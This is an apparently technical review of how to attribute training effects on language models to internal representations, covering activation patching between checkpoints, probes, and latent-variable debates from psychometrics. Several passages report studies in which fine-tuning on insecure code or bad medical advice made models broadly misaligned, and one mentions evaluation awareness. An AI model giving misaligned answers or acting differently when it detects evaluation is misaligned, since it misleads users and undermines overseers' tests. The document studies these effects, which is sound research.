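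Drake and Eberstadt conclude that opposing the persona works when the persona is a shortcut but can backfire when it is part of a larger solution. However, the first and last rows differ in the intervention as well as in the data and the training method. Removing a direction sets it to zero whatever the weights do, so training cannot restore it at that point in the network, whereas training can add back a fixed amount that has been subtracted. Removing the direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice would show whether the data or the kind of intervention made the difference.

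### What one average would hide

Suppose a developer pooled equal numbers of low-rank and full fine-tuning runs on insecure code and estimated a single indirect effect through the persona. The similarities of 0.11 and −0.10 average to almost no movement towards the persona. Multiplying that average by any average effect of the persona on behaviour gives an indirect effect of almost zero, so the developer would conclude that the persona played no part in either method.

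The error arises because the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 3 percentage points for low-rank training, and a = −1 and b = 0 for full fine-tuning. The indirect effect, ab, is 3 points for low-rank training and zero for full fine-tuning. The average a is zero, so multiplying the averages gives zero. The correct average of the two indirect effects is 1.5 points, though neither method has an effect of that size.

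Estimating each method separately would solve that problem but leave others. The 3.4% figure is the average of four low-rank runs. One of them gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, about as often as a model trained on secure code, while the other three averaged 4.5%. The persona's role may vary between runs that differ only in their random seed.

The timing of the intervention can reverse the sign of the share. For full fine-tuning on medical advice, removing the direction after training gives a share of 54%. If the blocked condition is instead the run that opposed the direction during training, the share is −48%, because misalignment rose by 9 points from a baseline of 19. The average of these two figures, 3%, has no useful meaning.

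We don't know whether the contrast between training methods extends beyond Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether their fine-tuning updated all of its weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest Llama 3 for the next comparison. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer who finds that a persona mediates misalignment under one training method cannot assume that it does so under another.

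## When training changes how a representation is used

In the persona studies, training made an internal property more or less active. Training can also leave a property unchanged and change what the rest of the model does with it. Suppose a model notices when a question rests on a false assumption but answers anyway. Training then teaches it to point out the error half the time. Let M be 1 when the model recognises the false assumption and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be the probability that the model points it out. On such questions M equals 1 before and after training, but the effect of M on Y rises from 0 to 0.5.

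| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | The original model | 0 |
| Y(1, M(1)) | The trained model | 0.5 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | The trained model, with recognition at its untrained level | 0.5 |
| Y(1, 0) | The trained model, with recognition ablated | 0 |

The total effect of training is 0.5. The indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is zero because M(1) and M(0) are the same. Yet ablating the recognition in the trained model removes the whole training effect.

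### What ablation measures

Training and an intermediate interact when training changes the effect of the intermediate on behaviour, from b to b + h in the notation of the first section. Since M(1) = M(0) + a, the total effect then has four parts:

total effect = c′ + hM(0) + ab + ah

The last two parts make up the indirect effect, a(b + h). The part hM(0) arises because the trained model uses the intermediate's existing level in a new way. It belongs to the direct effect, even though it would be zero without the intermediate. In the example, a, b and c′ are all zero, so hM(0) is the entire effect.

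Setting M to zero in the trained model removes (b + h)M(1), which equals a(b + h) + (b + h)M(0). Because of the second term, ablation overstates the indirect effect unless the intermediate was absent before training. The error is small for a persona that the original model hardly ever activates, but it could be large for evaluation awareness, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 may already have had near the start of post-training.

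Ablation alone therefore shows that the trained model depends on the intermediate, but it cannot establish the third claim, that the training effect passed through the intermediate. In the example, a developer who monitored recognition would see no change during training, and returning recognition to its earlier level would not undo the new behaviour.

### What models represent and what they answer

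In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for changes of this kind in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German newspaper segments, textbook summaries and short chat messages. Laubrock compared probes on the models' activations with the models' own answers, scoring each answer as the log probability of the word for "AI" minus that of the word for "human".

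The study measures success by sensitivity, written d′. Pick an AI text and a human text at random, and let p be the probability that the AI text gets the higher score. Then

d′ = √2 × z(p)

where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. A d′ of zero means that p is 50%, and a negative d′ means that the scores tend to rank human texts as more AI-like. A general tendency to answer "human" shifts all scores equally and leaves d′ unchanged.

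The median probe reached a d′ of 1.35 on the chats (p = 83%), 2.66 on the newspaper segments (97%) and 3.70 on the summaries (over 99%). The models' answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, with a mean change of −0.34 across the six model families (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). A fall of that size would lower p from 50% to roughly 40% in a model that started at chance.

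The mean change in sensitivity over three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the fall was in a graded preference that a user would rarely see.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did. The probes therefore show that the activations contain clues to authorship, but not that the models have a concept of AI writing.

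To test whether post-training changed these representations, Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and applied them to the other. At the text positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. We would expect this pattern if training mainly changed the readout. However, many probes on the newspaper segments and summaries had the maximum score, so small changes would not show.

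In another experiment, Laubrock supplied the information in the prompt, telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would shift the log odds of every answer by 2.77 between the two versions. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. The same statement had a much larger effect after training, partly because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

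### Exchanging states between checkpoints

Probes cannot show which representation carried a change in the answers. To find out which one did, Laubrock gave the same prompt to the base version of OLMo 2 and the version after supervised fine-tuning. At one layer and a chosen set of positions, Laubrock replaced one version's activations with the other's and let the run continue.

Putting the base model's states into the fine-tuned model gives Y(1, M(0)), which no study of people can observe. Researchers can observe it here because they can run both checkpoints on the same prompt. They also set M directly, so an unmeasured common cause of M and Y cannot distort the result as it would in a regression across training runs.

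The choice of positions matters because the activation at each position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. Information about a text can reach the answer only through the question and the answer cue that follow the text. The table shows d′ on the textbook summaries.

| States exchanged | Base model with fine-tuned states | Fine-tuned model with base states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.50 |
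| Text, any of 12 layers from 2 to 32 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
| After the text, layer 14 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

The states of the text accounted for none of the change in either direction. The states after the text accounted for all of it from layer 12 onward, where exchanging them moved the base model from −0.12 to −0.50. Below layer 12 the change was spread more widely, and the instruction before the text accounted for a third to a half of it at some layers.

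If M is the representation of the text, OLMo 2 therefore resembles the opening example: the indirect effect is near zero and the readout has changed. Deleting the clues to authorship from the fine-tuned model's text states would probably bring d′ back to about zero. The harm from fine-tuning would then seem to disappear, even though those states did not mediate it.

If M is instead the state after the text, the indirect effect is the whole effect. This is partly inevitable, because everything training changes has to reach the state just before the answer. The informative findings are that the change in that state was complete by layer 12 of 32 and that the text states did not contribute.

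The result has two weaknesses. OLMo 2 was already slightly worse than chance before fine-tuning, and p fell only from 47% to 36%. Each exchange covered only one layer. By layer 12, the later positions have already attended to the text in the layers below, while an exchange at layer 2 misses any changes in how layers 3 to 12 encode it. Exchanging the text states at all layers at once would settle the question, but Laubrock did not try this.

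The result also does not hold for every model. In Apertus, another open model, replacing the base model's text states with the fine-tuned ones at layers 2 to 12 moved the base model by 22% to 46% of the difference between the two versions. Fine-tuning had changed both how Apertus encoded the texts and how it used them.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements of truth. Laubrock asked the models about statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", using 748 pairs with one true and one false statement in each. Probes at the end of the prompt separated true from false perfectly in every base model. But the base models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, which is the maximum for this test.

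The two base models may have been responding to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. The probe ranked the negated statements in reverse order in both base models and in the correct order after fine-tuning.

The exchange shows that the change in OLMo 2 was not only in the readout, even though the probes were perfect both before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of the improvement that fine-tuned states produced in the base model.

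| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The base model's own upper layers could give mostly correct answers once they had the fine-tuned representation of the statement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had improved the input to those layers. A probe that already has a perfect score cannot show such an improvement, and the probes here read only the end of the prompt. The share carried by the statement states then falls in later layers as the information moves to the positions after the statement. In Apertus, that share never exceeded 23%.

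### When the two directions disagree

Swapping states between the base and post-trained models can have very different effects depending on the direction. In Gemma 3 4B, Laubrock put the post-trained model's statement states into the base model at layer 11, which produced at most 19% of the improvement. Putting the base model's statement states into the post-trained model at the same layer removed almost all of it, reducing d′ from 3.42 to 0.09. The base model rarely used either of the two answer words, so its scores are less reliable, but the difference between the two directions is large.

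The first exchange measures Pearl's version of the indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and the second measures Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). As with the drug and the aspirin, the improvement seems to need both a changed representation and changed weights that can use it.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues call the difference between the two the mediated interaction, which is ah in the linear model. They studied ordinary patching, in which the cause is a change of prompt, and found that the direction of patching can determine which parts of a model seem important. For example, one component of GPT-2 helps identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Patching its normal activation into a run on an altered prompt raised the score for the correct name by 2.58, but replacing that activation in a run on the normal prompt lowered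 the score by only 0.29.

This interaction disappears between two prompts if everything after the component is linear, but even then it can remain between two checkpoints, because the weights that read the component differ. The mediated interaction is also zero whenever training leaves the intermediate unchanged. In the opening example both exchanges give zero, so agreement between the two directions does not show that training left the readout unchanged.

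### Two thousand labelled examples

The comparisons so far use models whose developers changed many things at once. In a controlled study, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a news article. The judgements were correct in one condition and random in another. The table gives d′ averaged over three runs per condition.

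| Test texts | Conversations only | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on the chats. Probes at the text positions worked almost as well when transferred between the base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use clues it already represented.

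The failure on the chats supports this explanation. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to detect AI news articles, and it ranked the chats in the wrong order. If fine-tuning taught the model to use the same signal, the model should make the same mistakes. The fine-tuned models' scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of .68 with the probe's, compared with .04 after training on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences in the news articles correlated less strongly with the models' scores (.32 and .43), so shared vocabulary doesn't fully account for the match.

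This comparison is the study's best evidence that training data can change h while leaving M nearly constant, because the conditions differ only in the added judgements. It does not explain why the developers' own fine-tuning lowered sensitivity. Training on conversations alone did not reproduce that drop, perhaps because the run used only 2% of the original data and low-rank training. Laubrock found 2,685 requests in the original data to judge whether statements were true, and none to judge authorship. This is consistent with the improvement on negated statements but does not prove that those examples caused it.

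### When an exchange is valid

An exchange avoids the problem of unmeasured common causes, but it depends on other conditions, including that the imported activations represent the same things in the receiving model as in the donor. This is plausible for two checkpoints that share a pretraining run, though it still needs testing. Laubrock reports that the arrangement of the text activations in OLMo 2 was almost identical before and after post-training, with a similarity of at least 0.97. But that measure ignores rotation, so it would still be 1 if training had rotated the whole space, even though the receiving model's later layers could then no longer process the imported activations correctly. The successful transfer of probes is better evidence that the two checkpoints' activations are compatible.

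The exchange must also not disrupt the receiving model. When Laubrock combined the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus with the base model's upper layers, d′ on the summaries was −0.50, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. Taken literally, this means those eight layers carried nearly 200% of the effect. On a control judgement that fine-tuning had hardly changed, the same combinations stayed close to the two original models, which is evidence against general damage. But the models did well on the control and were near chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

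*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a clearer case of disruption. In Gemma 3 1B, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction under study did about as much damage as doing so along comparison directions. The researchers attribute this to how far the two models' representations had moved apart.

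Another condition is that the exchange covers the whole intermediate and nothing else. Asiaee proves that if training changed only the computations in certain components, copying the outputs of all of them into the original model reproduces the trained model exactly. The theorem rarely applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight. A partial copy can even do better than the trained model. In one biomedical test, copying the outputs of sixteen components recovered 107% of the improvement from training.

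Finally, the exchanged state must come before the model has settled on an answer. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) took models trained to forget certain knowledge and restored their correct answers on a multiple-choice test by importing activations from the original model. They then shuffled the answer options, but only in the original model's copy of each question. At the layer they tested in one model, the receiving model chose the letter that was correct in the shuffled copy 61% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own copy 13% of the time, so the imported activations already contained the choice itself.

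### Stitching misaligned models to their originals

Sharma and Trivedi's main method, activation stitching, replaces one checkpoint's activations at a single layer with another's at every position, including each token the model writes. This amounts to running the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of the other. They applied it to a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

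Importing the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 19 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%. Importing them at layer 20, about 40% of the way through the network, reduced misaligned answers to 5.0%. The fine-tuned layers above could not restore the misalignment from the original model's representation. Medical advice recovered less completely, scoring 58 out of 100 with the import at layer 20, compared with 82 for the original model. The representation at one layer can therefore account for most of the effect of training on one behaviour and much less of its effect on another.

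The controls make disruption an unlikely explanation. In the 7-billion-parameter version, stitching at layer 10 lowered misalignment from 35% to 4%. Adding random noise of the same size as the change from stitching, or rotating that change at random, left misalignment between 23% and 39% at every layer.

The reverse stitch again gave a different result. Importing the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment by the middle layers, but giving the original model the fine-tuned lower layers produced misalignment only when most of the layers were fine-tuned. At a middle layer, the indirect effect is therefore nearly the whole effect when measured in the fine-tuned model, but much smaller under Pearl's definition. As Sharma and Trivedi point out, removing a behaviour at some layer does not show that training installed it below that layer. Training may also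 have changed the layers above in ways that matter only when they receive a fine-tuned representation.

### Recall that fell while a probe showed no trend

Reinforcement training may also change how a model uses information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of training on programming tasks. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a list pairing names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one name. With ten pairs, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510. A probe retrained at each checkpoint showed no trend in how well it recovered the correct task.

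The pattern suggests that the model kept the information but used it less well, though the evidence is thin. There were only five checkpoints, and with 300 trials at each, the fall of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.04 if the trials are independent. Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that the lack of a detectable trend does not mean the information stayed constant. In another of their measurements on the same kind of training, the accuracy of a newly trained probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792.

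Recall also counts only the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives the first of two answers a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses the first answer, even though the second answer's score always shows which one is correct. Lower recall can therefore come from a shift in the scores, even if no information is lost in computing them. Such a shift does not affect Laubrock's d′.

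Even a probe with constant accuracy would not show that the model used the information at either checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha recovered some of the lost recall by steering the model towards the answer that the probe found. This shows that steering can help, but not why recall fell. They did not exchange states between checkpoints, but putting the early checkpoint's representation of the list into the late model would help show whether training had changed the representation or how the model reads it.

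## When a named representation changes but does not carry the improvement

Most claims about training name a property, such as caution or a persona, but swapping states between checkpoints does not test whether the name is correct. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sharpen a representation that earlier researchers had identified and named. The representation became sharper and the model's answers improved greatly, but copying the sharper representation into the original model changed almost nothing.

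### Months on a circle

The model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" It seems to treat them as ordinary addition, in this case adding 4 to 6 (June) to get 10 (October). It was always right when the sum was 12 or less but often failed when the count went past December, and its overall accuracy was 36.3%.

Inside the model, numbers lie on circles. On a circle with period T, the number v sits at

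(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

so with T = 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point. The plane that contains such a circle is called a Fourier plane. Todd and colleagues chose periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, both for the starting month and for the number of months to add. A period of 2 needs only one coordinate, so the eight planes have 14 coordinates in total, out of the 4,096 in an activation.

The team trained the model in two ways, using only questions with sums up to 24. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. The other method adjusted the weights in layer 4 to move the activations in layer 18 closer to ideal circles, without using the answers, and raised accuracy to 73.3%. Training towards circles in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, so the choice of planes mattered.

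This looks like good evidence that sharper circles carried the improvement. The researchers tested this by copying activations from the circle-trained model into the original model at layer 18.

| Copied into the original model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The 14 named coordinates | 37.3% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% |
| The 16 directions that training changed most | 68.9% |
| The 64 directions that training changed most | 73.0% |

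The total effect of training is 37 percentage points. The indirect effect through the named coordinates is one percentage point, using Pearl's definition. The 64 unnamed directions recover almost all of the gain.

The random directions are a weak control, because 64 of them together contain on average only 1.6% of the squared size of any change. The successful directions also had an advantage, because the team selected them for how much they changed on the test questions. Neither point is evidence that the named coordinates carry the improvement, but the patch could have come too late to show their effect. If layers 5 to 17 had already used the sharper circles to compute a better sum, copying the circles at layer 18 would miss that contribution. Copying them at earlier layers would test this.

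The team found the same pattern on a second task, in which the model has to end each line of text at a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a helix. Training towards an ideal helix cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the resulting helix coordinates into the original model cut it only to 12.9. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error more, to 4.6, but hardly changed the helix. The helix's fit to the ideal shape rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after helix training.

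The model relies on a character count. When Todd and colleagues removed the three directions along which activations varied most with the count, the error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing the helix coordinates, which track the same count, had little effect at the widths used in training. Two sets of directions can therefore both be correctly labelled as a character count but affect behaviour to different degrees.

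### What the label adds

The estimate of a × b is the same whatever we call the intermediate, so it can't show whether the name is right. In the months task, training probably both sharpened the circles and changed something else that improved the answers. A regression across many training runs could then attribute the improvement to the circles, as it did to caution in world B.

One result suggests that training aimed at one representation can improve behaviour mainly by changing something else. Training only the circles with period 2, which distinguish odd numbers from even ones, raised accuracy to 63.0%. Knowing whether a month is odd or even still leaves six possible answers, so most of that gain probably came from other changes.

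Todd and colleagues also tried to identify what the 16 successful directions represent. For each question, they replaced the values along these directions with the average for all questions that had the same sum. Accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 68.9% when they copied the question's own values. Averaging over questions with the same number of added months gave 22.2%, and over questions with the same starting month 20.7%, both worse than the original model. The directions therefore seem to carry mainly the sum. The researchers describe the 60.5% as 82.5% of the trained model's performance, but that includes questions the original model could already answer, and as a share of the improvement it is 65%.

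Naming the directions by correlation would have given a different answer, because the number of added months explained 64% of the variance in the change that training produced, compared with 44% for the sum.

Even "the sum" may be the wrong name, because questions with the same sum also have the same answer. An average over those questions could represent the answer, such as October, as easily as the sum, such as 10. Copying activations between questions that share an answer but not a sum would help to separate the two. For example, four months after June (6 + 4 = 10) and 21 months after January (1 + 21 = 22) are both October.

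### How a better score can come with a worse name

Adding directions to an intermediate usually raises its mediation score, but it can weaken the evidence that its name is accurate. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studies what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model knows. The treatment is the wording of the prompt, and none of the models received further training. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is an unverified rumour that it is purple. The confident wording made the model much more likely to answer "purple". On facts held out for testing, the gap between the two wordings was 89 percentage points.

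To find a direction for authority, they subtracted the average activations for weak wording from those for confident wording, using only prompts in which the claim was true. They then took pairs of prompts with false claims and exchanged the values along this direction at eight layers. The mediation score is

(rise with weak wording + fall with confident wording) / (2 × gap)

A score of 1 means that the exchange fully swapped the two behaviours. The authority direction scored 0.326. In the main experiment, Shih and colleagues report that the exchange closed 68% of the gap in the same model. That figure is the sum of the two effects rather than their average, so it corresponds to 0.34 on this scale.

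The name "authority direction" has some support at this stage. The researchers built control directions from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. In Qwen, the authority direction had 18 times the effect of the strongest control. In Llama and OLMo, it had only 2.9 and 2.2 times the effect.

The team then added up to three more directions, taken from the differences between confident and weak wording when the claim was false. The score rose to 0.691 with two directions, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. To check whether the additions were specific to authority, they shuffled the labels "confident" and "weak" among the prompts, built new directions from the shuffled data and repeated the exchange, doing this 99 times. All 99 shuffled sets scored at least as high as the real one with two directions, and 66 did with four, so knowing which prompts were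 authoritative gave no advantage in choosing the directions.

Directions found with shuffled labels can score this well because shuffling affects only which directions are chosen. The exchange still copies real values between a confident prompt and a weak one, so any direction along which the two differ a lot may change the answer. When the claim is false, some of these directions may carry the model's choice between "purple" and "green". That choice is a result of the authority effect, so it would explain the effect poorly. Copying the entire activation would probably score close to 1, but this would not support any particular name for what was copied.

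A developer who picked the intermediate with the highest score would choose four directions over one. The single direction carries less of the effect, but there is better evidence that it represents authority. The fairest comparison for a named intermediate is therefore with sets that have the same number of directions but were chosen without regard to that name.

A second check is whether the direction works on another task. When Shih and colleagues used the colour direction on questions about what objects are made of, it closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for a direction built from those questions. But values from the colour prompts closed 68% of the gap when inserted along the materials direction. The model seems to encode how authoritative a claim is in both tasks, but along largely different directions.

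With one set of facts about US states and another about countries, an authority direction from either set separated confident from weak wording almost perfectly in the other. Exchanging values along that direction had almost no effect, but this was tested only one layer at a time, so exchanging them at several layers at once might still have an effect.

### States a model never reaches by itself

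Intervening on even a well-chosen direction can mislead if it pushes the model into a state that never arises in normal use, because later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about how the model usually works. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every copied value occurs naturally.

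Suppose all of a model's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The researchers prove that mixing coordinates eventually produces a state outside the natural region for nearly any shape of region other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and exchanging directions learned by an algorithm.

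Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They construct a small network with three units that assigns a state to class A if any unit is active. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

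The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third of the units that take these states as input is inactive for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. The network outputs "A", as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that no natural state activates.

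One remedy is to move the altered state to the nearest point between natural states of the intended class, but this can remove a genuine effect, because an average of natural states may be unnatural. In the example, the remedy gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer "A" disappears. Grant and colleagues take the disappearance as confirmation that the unnatural state produced the effect, but the new point is also the average of the two real A states, and it activates none of the three units. The averages that Todd and colleagues used to name their directions may also be unnatural.

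Another remedy is to add a penalty to the algorithm's objective during the search for directions, based on the distance between each altered state and the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a small artificial network, directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training set. The penalty does not distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues say it lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating them. They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts, since a change that does nothing in one context may alter behaviour in another.

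When studying an effect of training, distance from the natural states cannot be the only criterion for judging an intervention, because Y(0, M(1)) by design gives the original model something that only training produces. But the objection limits what the months experiment proves. Copying the 14 coordinates put sharp circles next to an unimproved sum, a combination that perhaps neither model ever produces. The circles might still matter in the trained model, where they occur with an improved sum. Todd and colleagues copied states only into the original model. Copying the original model's circles into the trained model would show whether its improvement depends on the sharp circles.

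### One cause or a summary of several?

Psychologists disagree about latent variables in a similar way. When answers to a questionnaire correlate, one underlying cause may produce them all, or the common factor may only summarise several things with different effects.

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) describes a study of 76,362 nurses in which researchers measured social integration by adding up scores for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. The highest-scoring quarter had a 21% lower rate of new heart disease than the lowest-scoring quarter. When the researchers examined the components separately, only frequent attendance at religious services was associated with less heart disease. Attendance itself may not be the cause, but "social integration" is a doubtful name for the cause.

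Such a score can still have a causal interpretation, although its coefficient describes a mixture of underlying states rather than a single cause. VanderWeele imagines two groups of people with the same background, and gives each person in one group a state drawn at random from people who score 11 and each person in the other a state drawn at random from people who score 10. If there are no unmeasured common causes, the coefficient of the score is the difference in outcome between the groups.

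This interpretation does not make a × b safe, because training may change a different part of the mixture from the part that affects behaviour. Suppose a caution score S is the average of two components, checking facts (F) and refusing doubtful requests (R), each with variance 1 within each training group. Only checking facts makes behaviour safer:

Y = 0.5F + error

A regression of Y on S within each group gives b = 0.5, however strongly F and R correlate. If training raises R by 1.6 and leaves F unchanged, the score rises by 0.8, so the estimated indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Yet training has not changed behaviour, and neither component carried any effect. The regression would also estimate a direct effect of −0.40, which cancels the indirect effect.

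VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, turn the dispute into something that data can partly settle. They distinguish a basic factor model, in which one factor explains the correlations between indicators, from a structural one, in which everything that affects the indicators, or is affected by them, is connected to them only through the factor. A good fit supports only the basic model. The structural model makes a further prediction. If two groups differ in any other variable, such as a treatment or a later outcome, the differences in their indicators must be proportional to the weights:

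(difference in indicator i) / λᵢ = (difference in indicator j) / λⱼ

Suppose the three indicators of caution have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and training raises caution by 0.8. The indicators should then rise by 0.80, 0.64 and 0.40. If the third did not change, the claim that a single cause explains the changes would be wrong, even if the indicators correlated as one factor predicts. The earlier check that indicators keep their meaning partly tests this for training, but not for later behaviour.

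The two statisticians applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a well-established five-item questionnaire. Earlier researchers had found that people in the top third were 26% less likely to die within four years than people in the bottom third. Four items had similar associations with mortality (risk ratios of 0.72 to 0.85). The fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives again, had a ratio of 0.98. With data on 12,135 people, the test rejected a single structural factor (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). A second version, which does not require estimating the weights, also rejected it.

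VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that rejection does not make the scale a bad one, and that an average of its items may still be a useful outcome. Rejection also does not reveal the correct structure. If a factor passed the test with many treatments and outcomes, that would justify some confidence in a structural reading, though it would not prove it.

### The case for latent variables

Defenders of latent variables can reply that social integration was not a fair test, because its index adds up components that make up the construct, as a quality-of-life score does. The review *Social connection and cognitive health* points out that such scales assume equal weights and no measurement error. These assumptions often fail, which the review gives as a reason to model the latent constructs explicitly. The life-satisfaction result is harder to dismiss this way, because the scale's developers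 used factor analysis to build it.

If a single factor fails, researchers can also add others so that the model matches the real causes of the answers, as *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* recommends. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's argument allows for this, because their constraints extend to several latent variables, provided there are fewer latent variables than indicators.

The case for a latent variable is that it can represent a common cause of its indicators, which a summary of them cannot. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that if the model is true, the indicators "triangulate on their common cause", so researchers can learn about the cause from what the indicators share. Borsboom (2006) contrasts latent variables with principal components, which are weighted sums that an analyst computes from test scores and so cannot have caused those scores.

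The contrast is less sharp inside a neural network. Todd and colleagues computed their 16 directions in much the same way as principal components, yet inserting values along them changed the model's answers. The directions summarise internal states that come before the answer, whereas a personality score summarises answers people have already given. A summary of internal states can carry an effect even if no single concept describes it.

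In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the usual models make sense only if latent variables really exist. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, describes a reply by the philosopher Hood, who holds that a researcher can use such a model without believing that its latent variables exist. Borsboom and colleagues also say that differences in a latent variable may cause differences between people's scores without the variable being a cause within any one person.

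The same limit applies to training runs. A caution factor might explain why some of the 400 runs behave more safely than others, even if it doesn't correspond to anything a researcher could increase inside a single model. Patching and steering, by contrast, test what happens within a particular model. Before naming a direction after the factor, a developer could check whether runs with higher factor scores have higher activation along that direction, and whether steering along it moves all three indicators of caution in proportion to their weights.
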